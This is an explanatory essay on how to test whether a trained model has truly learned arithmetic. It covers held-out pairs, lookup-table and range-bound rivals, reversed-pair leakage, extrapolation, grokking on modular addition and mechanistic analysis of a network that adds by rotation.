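# How to test whether a trained model has learned arithmetic

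## What must be ruled out before a model can be said to add

Addition is a function, a rule that assigns one answer to each pair of numbers. It assigns 125 to 68 and 57, whether or not anyone has worked out that sum. A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the formula on example sums and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers. There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, but only finitely many can be used for training or testing. A model that answers sums correctly may therefore compute addition, or it may compute some other function that agrees with addition on every sum anyone has tried.

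The difference matters in practice even for large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits each. Every model that did the sum without running code fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) cites earlier studies on both sides of the question of whether such models generalise or merely recall stored answers.

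### Training, testing and scoring

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) distinguish two kinds of error in their standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning*. Training error is the share of the training examples that a model gets wrong. True error is the probability that the model is wrong on a new example drawn at random from the same source as the training examples. The training error can be computed exactly from the training data, but the true error has to be estimated from examples not used in training.

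For that reason, practitioners split their examples into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to choose everything else, such as the network's size or when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until those choices are final, because whoever picks the best of fifty versions by validation score is partly picking the luckiest. The textbook Deep Learning with Python describes the overfitting that happens without such a split, in which the training score keeps improving after a few passes through the data but the score on new data diverges from it. European law makes the same distinctions, and the AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on the market.

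Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values, and the examples usually arrive in random order. A single number, the random seed, determines both. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models, which may have learned different things.

Exact match suits models that write out digits, and counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. Mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between a model's outputs and the targets, suits models whose output is a quantity. If a model outputs 125, 126 and 123 when the target is 125 each time, the MSE is (0 + 1 + 4) / 3, or about 1.67, and the exact match score is one in three.

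Marking digit by digit can mislead badly. If the correct answer is 1000, an answer of 2000 gets three of the four digits right but is off by 1000, while 999 gets none right but is off by only 1. Padding makes this worse. If answers are written in ten slots, so that 530 becomes 0000000530, a model that writes only zeros gets eight of the ten slots right. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, avoid this kind of score for that reason and mark by exact match on the whole number.

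### Three functions that agree on the training pairs

The whole numbers from 0 to 99 form 10,000 ordered pairs. A model trained on 8,000 of these pairs and their sums might get all 8,000 right, but at least three quite different functions would produce that score.

A model that gives correct answers on its training data may be adding, or it may be using a lookup table, which returns the stored answer for any pair in the training set without computing anything. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe such a predictor as a warning. It outputs the recorded label if the input occurs in the training data, and 0 otherwise. Its training error is zero on any dataset, but in their example of predicting whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness, its true error is one half, no better than tossing a coin.

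The remaining alternative to addition is a range-bound formula, a function that computes correct answers, even for unfamiliar pairs, but only within the interval of values that the training examples cover (the training range). The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a clear example in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke imagines a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57, and a sceptic who suggests that this person has always meant "quaddition" by "plus". Quaddition gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person's past sums fit quaddition and addition equally well.

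With the threshold moved up to 100, quaddition becomes a rival for the model in the example. The three functions then behave as follows.

| Function | 12 + 30 (in the training set) | 41 + 27 (held out, in range) | 250 + 250 (out of range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 68 | 500 |
| Lookup table | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Range-bound formula | 42 | 68 | 5 |

The training pairs fit all three functions equally well, so something other than the data must determine which one a training run produces. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into a learner before it receives any data. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no learning succeeds without such a bias. The design of a model can therefore make addition a more likely outcome, but whether a particular run learned addition must be tested.

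### Why held-out pairs are the minimum test

A perfect score on the training pairs is no evidence that a model adds rather than looks up answers in a table, because a lookup table of those pairs and their sums would also score perfectly. Using more training pairs or stricter marking does not help, since a larger table would still give every correct answer. Addition and the table differ only on pairs outside the training set. A test must therefore at least use held-out pairs, which the tester removes before training and uses only after training ends.

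On the 2,000 held-out pairs of the example, the textbook's table answers 0 every time and is right at most once, for 0 + 0. But ten of the 100 ordered pairs of single digits add up to 9, so a program that always answers 9 scores 10% on them without doing any arithmetic. A held-out score therefore needs a baseline. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes one way to get it for language models that receive further training on invented arithmetic. In one of its rules, the answer is always the true sum plus 18. The matching control adds a random offset between 1 and 18, drawn afresh for each addition, so that no rule connects the training answers with the held-out ones. The control's score on held-out additions comes from chance and memory, and a model trained on the real rule has to beat that score.

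Testing a model on held-out pairs also requires knowing what was in its training data. A correct answer to 3 + 5 is weak evidence that the model can add if 5 + 3 was in the training set. The problem is greater with language models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums in one evaluation appeared in the model's published training data.

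A model that is wrong on some pairs can still get a perfect score on a held-out test by chance. If it is wrong on a share ε of all the pairs from which the tester draws, the chance that it gets n independent draws right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−εn). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this inequality to bound the risk of a misleading training sample, and it also holds for a test sample if the model is fixed before the draw. With 100 test sums, a model that is wrong on 4.5% of pairs has a 1% chance of a perfect score. With 2,000 test sums, a model has that same chance only if it is wrong on about 0.23% of pairs. A few thousand held-out pairs are therefore enough to rule out a lookup table, unless the table covers nearly all the pairs in the range.

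### What an in-range test leaves standing

The first premise limits what the calculation can show, because the share ε refers only to the pairs from which the tester draws. In an in-range test, these all lie inside the training range. If a model has learned a formula that is exact inside that range but fails outside it, ε is zero, and no number of in-range test sums will reveal the failure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *Artificial Addition* describes calculators that look up sums instead of computing them. It imagines a world whose people add by instinct and have no theory of how they do it. Experts have typed a table of sums into the calculators by hand, covering numbers from zero to one hundred, and entering "two hundred plus two hundred" returns "Error: Outrange". Yudkowsky uses the story mainly to discuss repeating knowledge that one could not regenerate, but it also illustrates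 a problem for testing. A complete table for that range has 10,201 entries and is the same function as addition within it, so a test that uses only numbers up to one hundred cannot distinguish the two. Outside the range, Yudkowsky's calculators return an error, whereas a neural network will normally return some number for any input.

Testing a model on numbers larger or longer than any in training can show whether what it learned works only within the training range. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks on a task even simpler than addition, returning the number they received. The training numbers were between −5 and 5, and the test numbers were between −20 and 20. The researchers trained 100 networks of each design and averaged the results. The error rose steeply on both sides of the training range, most of all in designs whose internal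 units bend sharply or level off. Many of these networks could in theory have represented the right function exactly, but they had learned a different one that matched it within the training range.

Barman and colleagues report the same pattern for addition. They frame it as Kripke's puzzle, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. In one experiment, they added a component to GPT-2 small, an early language model, that lines up the digits of the two numbers in columns. After training on numbers of up to six digits, the model got 99.50% of answers exactly right on numbers in that range. Its score fell to 58.34% on numbers one or two digits longer and 1.36% on numbers three or four digits longer. About a trillion pairs of numbers have six digits or fewer, and the standard training set in these experiments had 50,000 examples, so storage alone cannot explain the score within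 the training range. The model must have computed some of its answers, but its failures on longer numbers show that it had not learned addition in general.

Failure on numbers longer than those in training doesn't by itself show that a model can't add. As Barman and colleagues acknowledge, longer numbers test both the ability to represent a long numeral and the ability to apply the addition procedure to it. People who know how to add also make mistakes in thirty-digit sums. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned the rule to get worse gradually as numbers get longer, and they treat a sudden collapse just past the training range as a sign that it hasn't learned the rule. This criterion seems reasonable, though it only describes how accuracy declines and doesn't set a passing score.

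A model that adds correctly outside its training range may still be computing quaddition with a higher threshold. Barman and colleagues argue that right answers on a finite set of longer sums cannot rule this out. Strictly speaking, they are correct, unless there are so few possible inputs that a tester can check every pair. But some thresholds are more plausible than others. A breakdown at the edge of the training range has an obvious cause, since nothing in training constrained the formula beyond that edge. A breakdown at ten times that range would need some other cause, which a tester can look for, such as a limit on the length of input the model accepts. Kripke's sceptic was also asking a harder question, about what a person meant by a word, whereas a tester can find out what a trained model outputs for 68 + 57 by running it.

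Models need not match any one of these functions neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models answer simple arithmetic questions and found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Many small units respond to conditions such as one of the numbers falling within a certain interval, and their combined effect usually favours the right answer. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) identifies a shortcut that is rarely wrong within the training range. A language model writes the leading digit first, before it has dealt with any carry from the right, and the shortcut looks only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, that column holds 4 and 5, which make 9, so the carry depends on the column after it, and the shortcut cannot determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Only one in ten pairs of random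 digits adds up to 9, so two-number sums come out right most of the time, and the weakness becomes clear when the model adds several numbers at once.

### Noise in the score

Even on a well-chosen test, measurement noise can make a weak model look good or a good model look weak. Wrong labels, meaning errors in the target answers, encourage overfitting when they occur in training data, as a chapter summary from the publisher Manning notes, and cause right answers to be marked wrong when they occur in test data. Lenient scoring accepts answers that strict scoring would reject. Bie and colleagues, for example, mark whichever string of digits in a reply comes closest to the true sum, which does no harm in a study of failures but would weaken a claim of success. A held-out score is a statistical estimate, as the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explains,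 so a small or unrepresentative test sample makes it unreliable. With 100 sums, the score of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of five percentage points. Results can also vary between training runs and between attempts. One seed may produce a model that adds where another does not, and a language model that picks its words partly at random may get a sum right on the fifth try after four wrong answers.

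## Sums of handwritten digits, tested on pairs the network never saw

Single digits form only 100 ordered pairs, from (0, 0) to (9, 9), and a network can easily memorise 100 answers. Bloice, Roth and Holzinger (2019; journal version 2021), in *Performing Arithmetic Using a Neural Network Trained on Digit Permutation Pairs*, tested addition at this scale by keeping some pairs out of training altogether. They used pictures of two handwritten digits side by side, each labelled only with the sum. A picture of a 5 and a 0 was labelled 5, and nothing in the data indicated that it contained two digits or the value of either.

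The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 labelled images. For each ordered pair, the researchers made 1,000 pictures by joining randomly chosen images of the two digits. They trained the network on 90 pairs and tested it on the other ten. They took the training and test images from separate parts of MNIST, so both the pairs and the handwriting were new in the test. They did this for ten different splits of the 100 pairs.

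They modelled their network on LeNet5, an early design for reading digits. It was convolutional, meaning that it scanned each image for local patterns. It produced a single number instead of choosing from a list of possible sums, and training minimised the mean squared error between that number and the correct sum. For one test picture of a 2 and a 9, the output was 11.1652.

The usual benchmark for this task, MNIST-Addition, tests models on new handwritten images but does not hold out any digit pairs. *Convex and Bilevel Optimization for Neuro-Symbolic Inference and Learning* (2024) describes training sets of 600, 6,000 or 50,000 images, joined at random. Even the smallest gives 300 sums of two single digits, which should include about 95% of the 100 possible ordered pairs by chance. A model that reads the digits and looks up their sum in a table can therefore do very well.

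### How much error to forgive

Across the ten splits, the average MSE on held-out pairs was 0.853. A program that always answers 9 would have an MSE of 16.5 over all 100 pairs, so the network had learned something that applied to new pairs. But its MSE on the training pictures was 0.066, about a thirteenth as large.

Bloice and colleagues also scored the outputs as right or wrong under three rules. The first rounds the output to the nearest whole number. The second accepts the whole number on either side of the output, so 7.1 counts as right for both 7 and 8, and any error smaller than 1 is accepted. The third allows an error of ±1. Its scores are higher than the second rule's, so the allowance presumably applies after rounding, which would allow errors of up to 1.5. The last column of the table gives the score of the best constant answer over all 100 pairs, as a baseline.

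| Rule | Error forgiven | Split 2 | Split 6 | Average of ten splits | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest whole number | below 0.5 | 43.0% | 92.2% | 70.9% | 10% |
| Either neighbouring whole number | below 1 | 90.9% | 95.5% | 88.5% | 19% |
| Within one | up to 1.5 | 96.2% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 28% |

Split 2's network was the worst of the ten after rounding, but it beats split 1's network under the second rule, which accepts either neighbouring whole number. Nearly half of split 2's answers were between 0.5 and 1 away from the true sum, so they are wrong after rounding but right under the second rule. Split 1's network scored 81% after rounding and 86% under the second rule.

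Bloice and colleagues treat the accuracies as a rough guide and the MSE as the truer measure, because training minimised squared error and never rewarded whole numbers. But a function that gives 7.4 for 3 + 5 is not addition, however small the error, and many other functions come equally close. *Learning to Execute* (2014), a study of networks that predict the output of computer programs, notes that on longer sums a model can add each column separately, ignore the carries and still score well if the test does not demand perfect output. The 70.9% is therefore the figure to quote for whole-number sums.

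Bloice and colleagues first suggested that the wrong answers came from misread digits and that the network added correctly. In the journal version they called this unlikely, since LeNet5 classifies about 99% of MNIST digits correctly. At that rate, misreading would affect only about one picture in fifty. They thought it more likely that some splits were harder than others. For example, the sum 18 comes only from 9 + 9, so a network that has not trained on that pair has never been given 18 as a target.

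Another reason the ten splits vary so much is that each tests only ten pairs. Thousands of pictures show those pairs, but if the network gets 7 + 8 wrong, it will get most pictures of a 7 and an 8 wrong. The sample size for testing whether it can add new pairs is therefore closer to ten than to 10,000. A network that is wrong on 37% of all pairs would still have about a 1% chance of getting all ten right.

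The gap between training and test error could come from either the new handwriting or the new pairs. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, separated these two sources in an experiment with sums of three images. They took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten symbols, gave them the values 0 to 9, and showed each exactly once in training, among ordinary digits. The test pictures contained two of these characters together, so the combination was new but the images were not. Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. A fourth, which mixed the three images from its first layer onwards, had a training loss of 0.0023 but a test loss of 22.97, so the training scores would not have revealed the difference.

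One of the three successful networks was designed to add up its three outputs, so it only had to learn the value of each image. The experiment also shows that memorising can help a network add. When Zhou and colleagues discouraged large weights during training, which kept the networks from memorising the rare characters, the test losses of the three rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A model has to store the value of each symbol, and a held-out test of addition is meant to check whether it has also stored the sums.

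### The same pair in the other order

When a tester holds out (3, 8), the training set usually still contains (8, 3), which has the same sum. Suppose 10 of the 100 digit pairs are held out at random, and a lookup table stores the sums of the other 90. If a pair is missing, the table returns the sum stored for the reversed pair, if there is one. A held-out pair has two different digits with probability 0.9, and its reverse is then one of the 99 other pairs, 90 of which are in training. On average, the table will therefore answer 0.9 × 90/99, or about 82%, of the held-out pairs correctly without doing any addition.

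This calculation about an imaginary table doesn't show that the network of Bloice and colleagues worked this way, and the table has the advantage of starting from digits already read. But the table's accuracy of 82% is higher than the network's 70.9%, so accuracy alone cannot exclude such a table. The MSE cannot exclude it either. If the table uses a neighbouring entry when both orders are missing, for example by giving the sum of (4, 5) for (4, 4), it will almost always be off by exactly 1 in those cases. Its MSE would then be about 0.18, well below the network's 0.853.

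Somewhat better evidence comes from splits that held out both orders of a pair. In one, the network gave 9.97 for a picture of 4 and 6 and 10.07 for a picture of 6 and 4. In another example, it gave 3.73 for 1 and 3 and 4.24 for 3 and 1. A network that had only memorized the training sums and learned to swap the digits would have had no stored answer for either order. However, each result comes from a single picture, which the researchers chose to illustrate correct answers, and a random split of this size holds out both orders of only 0.4 pairs on average.

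The tester can fix this by treating the two orders of a pair as one item and holding out whole items. Single digits form 55 such items, 45 with two different digits and ten doubles such as (4, 4). Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks*, ran experiments with and without this precaution. Their networks took an image of a sum such as 6+19 and classified it as one of the possible answers. When one order of each pair was in the training set and the other was in the test set, accuracy rose with the range of numbers, reaching almost 100% for numbers up to 299.

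Withholding both orders of a pair made the task much harder for small ranges of numbers. With single digits, the networks tested by Liu and colleagues failed on a withheld pair even when it was the only one withheld. With numbers up to 29, the networks needed 86% of all the images in training to get more than 90% of the rest right, while with numbers up to 299 they needed only 20%. When the researchers split that largest set at random, so that many pairs appeared in training in one order and in the test in the other, 15% was enough. The failure on single digits does not carry over directly to the network of Bloice and colleagues, because a network that outputs a quantity has a built-in ordering that places 11 between 10 and 12, while one that chooses from a list does not.

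The same leak can occur wherever the order of the inputs does not matter. *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning* (2022), which trained a model to simplify expressions containing certain special functions, raises the concern that the same terms might appear in one order in training and another in the test. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a random half-and-half split of ordered pairs as a way to prevent memorisation, but about half the test pairs will still appear in training in reverse order. A withheld pair can also appear in training in a different notation. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a model on sums in which letters could stand for numbers. When they withheld 1 + 3, they also withheld c + 3 wherever c equalled 1.

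### Numbers that are new to the model

Even if a tester withholds both orders of 3 + 8, the model has met 3 and 8 in other sums. A stricter test withholds the numbers themselves. Turcu and Fatehi (2024), in *Computational journey from numerical cognition to arithmetic ability*, a conference paper inspired by experiments in which bees and fish learned to add one, used three grades of test:

- both numbers appeared in training, but never together;
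- only one of the two numbers appeared in training;
- neither number appeared in training.

Biologists grade tests the same way when they predict which proteins interact, according to *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction*, which credits the scheme to Park and Marcotte. Both fields do this because a model may do well on a new pair by using what it has learned about each member separately, and only the stricter grades remove that advantage.

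Turcu and Fatehi joined two small recurrent networks, which process their input over a series of time steps. The first received two numbers and passed a single quantity to the second, which had to choose the sum from two options. They trained the networks more than 250 times with different seeds, and the resulting networks did well on new examples from the training regions. Accuracy fell significantly on the three test sets, and fell further on the harder ones. Larger networks did worse. Training some networks to output the sum as well helped, but even the best of these could not add accurately on the test sets. Choosing between two options is also an easy test, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and a rough estimate is enough when the wrong option is far from the sum.

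Linear networks, whose units only form weighted sums of their inputs, generalised very well. Addition is itself a weighted sum, with both weights equal to one, so these networks had a strong inductive bias towards the right answer.

An unseen number tests a model differently depending on how the number is written. The networks of Turcu and Fatehi received numbers as quantities, so a new number was a new point on a scale. Liu and colleagues used written numerals, in which a new number can consist of familiar digits. When they withheld all sums containing one number from training, their networks got every sum right. When they withheld 33 to 37 and 62 to 68, the networks made few errors, mostly on sums where both numbers were new, and most of the wrong answers were exactly ten too small. For 66 + 65, the network gave 121 a probability of 55% and the correct answer, 131, a probability of 44%.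 When they withheld every number from 60 to 69, the networks' accuracy collapsed. Liu and colleagues believe this happened because the networks had never seen a 6 in the tens position.

An even stricter test is to withhold one digit from all the training inputs. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained language models of up to 124 million weights, the size of GPT-2, on short sums and differences with no zeros in the inputs. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. None of the models could then solve problems containing zero, on any of five random seeds. When 64 of the 10,000 training examples were such problems, a model first trained on ordinary text got more than 60% right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%.

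This kind of failure is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned to add, because a person who can add will also get a sum wrong if they have never been told what one of the symbols stands for. The training answers did contain a clue, since 10 follows 9, but finding it is a different skill from adding. The results for other digits are more informative. When Zeng and colleagues withheld each digit in turn, the models did best on the middle digits and worst on 0 and 9. In base 8, they did worst on 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that the models were interpolating, or estimating a missing digit's value from its neighbours. A digit at the end of the range has neighbours on only one side.

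### Neighbouring inputs with very different answers

A network could also get held-out pairs right by interpolating. The sum of (3, 7) is 10 and the sum of (3, 9) is 12, and their average, 11, is the right answer for (3, 8). Any smooth function that fits the surrounding pairs will come close to the missing sum, even if (8, 3) is withheld as well. Maltoni and Ferrara, at the University of Bologna, addressed this problem in *Arithmetic with language models* (2024) by choosing a task in which inputs that look alike can have very different answers.

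Maltoni and Ferrara trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add binary numbers, which are written with only the digits 0 and 1. In binary, 1 + 126 is 01111111, or 127. Changing the last digit of the second number from 0 to 1 makes the sum 1 + 127, which is 10000000, so changing one input digit changes all eight output digits. A model that blends the answers to similar-looking inputs will usually get such sums wrong. The transformer wrote out each sum digit by digit, starting from the right. Both numbers ranged from 0 to 127, which gives 16,384 ordered pairs. Maltoni and Ferrara trained the model on three quarters of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

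The model learned addition in fewer than 50 passes through the training data and got practically every held-out sum exactly right, averaged over five runs. It learned multiplication in about 250 passes. As a control, the researchers kept the same inputs but replaced the sums with random strings of digits, which a model can only memorise. After 1,000 passes, the model had learned 87.8% of the training strings, and its score on held-out inputs had not improved. Because it memorised far more slowly than it learned to add, it is unlikely to have stored the sums.

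A random split leaves every held-out pair surrounded by training pairs, so the researchers also withheld whole blocks of 4,096 pairs. One block contained the pairs whose written digits were most similar to those of a chosen central pair. The other contained all pairs in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95, so each of these numbers appeared in training, but never with another from that range. They repeated the tests with a second transformer, nanoGPT.

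| Withheld pairs | Addition, main model | Addition, nanoGPT | Multiplication, main model | Multiplication, nanoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar in their digits | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Close in value | 93.7% | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.6% |

A model that had learned the addition procedure should do as well on numbers in the middle of the range as on any others. nanoGPT got nearly one sum in five wrong there, despite a perfect score on the random split. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the models convert the digits into quantities, estimate the result, and convert it back into digits. If so, the models were interpolating between values, even though the task ruled out interpolation between strings of digits. A further experiment supports this interpretation. When the researchers erased the information about the size of the sum from a middle layer of the main model, accuracy fell from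 100% to 0.13%, while erasing the same amount of other information did no harm.

Swapped twins, pairs with the same two numbers in reverse order, may account for part of the gap between the two blocks. The first block was centered on the pair 1010101 and 0101010, which differ in every position, so swapping the numbers of any pair close to it produces a pair far away from it. Every pair in that block therefore had its twin in training. In the second block, both numbers came from the same interval, so no pair did. The design of the blocks doesn't show whether the models used the twins. A block with the first number between 20 and 50 and the second between 70 and 100 would help test whether they did, because its pairs are close to one another in value but their twins would stay in training.

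## Modular addition, where the whole table can be checked

Modular addition divides a sum by a fixed number, called the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. For example, 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. With a modulus of 5, the only numbers used are the whole numbers from 0 to 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, compares the operation to moving around a clock, where counting past the last number leads back to 0.

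A modulus of p gives p numbers and so p² pairs. The question marks in this addition table for p = 5 stand for held-out pairs.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |

Researchers use larger tables, with 9,409 entries for a modulus of 97 and 12,769 for 113, but these are still small enough to check in full. The tester can try every pair left out of training, so the held-out score is a complete count instead of an estimate from a sample. The rule also can't break down on larger numbers, because the numbers modulo 97 stop at 96. A formula that is right for all of them is modular addition. But a perfect score is only weak evidence about ordinary addition, which has no largest number and involves carrying when numbers are written in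 digits.

### Generalisation after a million steps

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to complete tables of this kind for about a dozen operations, mostly modulo 97. They presented each number as a separate symbol, so the input did not show that 5 is next to 6. The networks therefore could not estimate a missing answer from its neighbours, as some of the networks in the previous section seem to have done, unless they first learned the order of the numbers from the table.

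The most striking result in the paper is for division rather than addition. Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number that, multiplied by y, gives x modulo 97. Power and colleagues trained a network on half of this table. It reached near-perfect accuracy on the training pairs in under 1,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. It took close to a million steps to reach the same accuracy on the held-out pairs, with very little sign of improvement before step 100,000.

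The researchers used the name grokking for this late, often sudden rise in held-out accuracy, which comes long after training accuracy is near perfect. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), they found it by accident when they let a small network train for much longer than usual. Modular addition, which Google's PAIR research team calls "the fruit fly of grokking", has since become the standard task for studying the effect.

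The delay for addition is usually much shorter than a million steps. To make the delay stand out in the division run, Power and colleagues allowed a million steps instead of their usual 100,000 and turned off weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a network trained on addition modulo 113 with weight decay needed only about 10,000 steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that, under identical settings, the delay is about three and a half times as long for multiplication modulo 97 as for addition modulo 97.

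The delay also depends on how much of the table the network trains on. Power and colleagues trained a network on a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. When the training share was around 25–30%, each percentage point of the table they removed from training increased the number of steps needed by 40–50%. With larger shares, training and held-out accuracy tend to rise together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for training, because with many more the delay disappears. Grokking is thus typical of networks with barely enough data to find the rule, and a network can learn modular addition without it.

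In the division run, the training score was already near perfect by step 1,000, so someone without a held-out set would have noticed no change after that. Someone who had a held-out set but stopped at the usual 100,000 steps would have found accuracy on it not far above the one in 97 expected from guessing. They might have concluded that the network could only memorise, which was true at that point but not after further training.

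Many practitioners stop training when the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, begins to rise on held-out examples. In the division run, the held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again, so this standard precaution would have ended the run even sooner.

The same caution applies to the failures that Power and colleagues report. On the operation x³ + xy² + y, their networks memorised the training pairs but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table. The researchers describe these networks as having found no real pattern in the data. That describes the networks when training stopped, but the division run is a reason not to assume that longer training would end the same way.

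Using the held-out pairs to decide when to stop training normally inflates the score. This matters less on a finite table, because if the network gets every held-out pair right, there are no other pairs it could get wrong.

### How one network adds

A complete and correct table establishes which function a network computes, but not how the network computes it. Nanda and colleagues investigated the second point by taking a trained network apart. They trained a transformer with a single layer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on all the others. It got nearly all of them right, whereas a lookup table that could also swap the two numbers would have got only about 30%. From the weights, the researchers worked out that the network was adding by rotation:

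1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network represents the angle by its cosine and sine. If k is 1, the number 110 sits at 350.4 degrees and the number 5 at 15.9 degrees.
2. It combines the two points using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is the point at the sum of the two angles. In the example this is 366.4 degrees, which is the same point as 6.4 degrees, the position of the number 2. Since 110 + 5 is 115, which leaves a remainder of 2, the answer is right. A full turn of the circle disappears just as a full 113 does.
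3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up these values for several choices of k and gives the answer with the highest total.

The last step is needed because, on a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When k is 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, almost a full circle. An answer that is 8 too large therefore scores 0.998 on that circle, against 1 for the right answer. Over all five circles, weighted equally, the same wrong answer totals only 1.40, while the right answer totals 5.

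The researchers checked this account by changing the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, its loss rose significantly. When they kept only those five frequencies, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making its predictions slightly worse. Blocking the ten signals that the final layer uses to choose an answer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, raised the loss to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. These results are stronger evidence than the formula's close fit to the outputs, because they show that the network depends on the parts the formula describes.

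Looking inside the network also showed how it answered the pairs it had trained on, which testing on held-out pairs cannot show. It might have gone on recalling those answers after it had learned the rule. To find out, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 steps, the loss without them fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about step 9,400, it rose, although the ordinary training and held-out losses barely moved. The network was gradually switching to rotation even for pairs it had already memorised. Held-out performance improved suddenly only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

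At step 9,000, then, the network would have scored poorly on a held-out test because most of its answers were wrong. That score would not have shown that the network already contained most of a working method for addition.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely. It also notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before they could track them, and they acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

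The method also took a lot of manual work on a very small network. Nanda later reviewed *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an online account of the same research, and wrote that the problem was "unusually easy" to analyse and that people often overrate the work. Networks that complete the table also don't all use the same procedure. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) mentions that researchers have identified at least two in transformers, known as the Clock and the Pizza. A perfect score on the table doesn't show which procedure a network uses.

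### Networks trained on wrong answers

The training answers in all these experiments were correct. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) instead trained two-layer networks with many wrong answers. They used half of the addition table modulo 97 for training and replaced 35% of its answers (about 1,650 of 4,700) with random numbers. The held-out answers stayed correct.

Without weight decay, a network scored close to 100% on both the training set and the held-out set. It reproduced the wrong answers it had trained on and gave the right answers for pairs it had never seen. A network can therefore both memorise and generalise, so evidence that it has memorised its training data is not evidence that it has failed to learn the rule.

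With strong weight decay, a network again got the held-out pairs right but scored only about 65% on the training pairs. It had learned the rule without memorising the errors in the training data. If the training data had a wrong answer for 3 + 4, the network gave the true one, which was marked wrong. The held-out score was therefore 35 points above the training score, the reverse of overfitting. With somewhat weaker weight decay, a network memorised some of the errors and corrected others. With even stronger weight decay, a network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

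The same arithmetic applies to errors in a test set. Suppose 35% of the held-out answers were also random. A model that adds perfectly would match the 65% that are still correct and about one in 97 of the random ones, since a random answer is sometimes right. Its expected score would be 0.65 + 0.35/97, or about 65.4%. A model that is right on a share s of all pairs would score about 0.65s + 0.0036. A score of 59% would therefore mean that it gets roughly 90% of the pairs right.

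A model can't be expected to score above the 65.4% ceiling by adding better, because random errors follow no rule it could learn. A score of 90% on such a test would suggest that the test answers had leaked into the training data. When the answers are quantities instead of symbols, noise in the test labels raises the lowest error a perfect model can reach.

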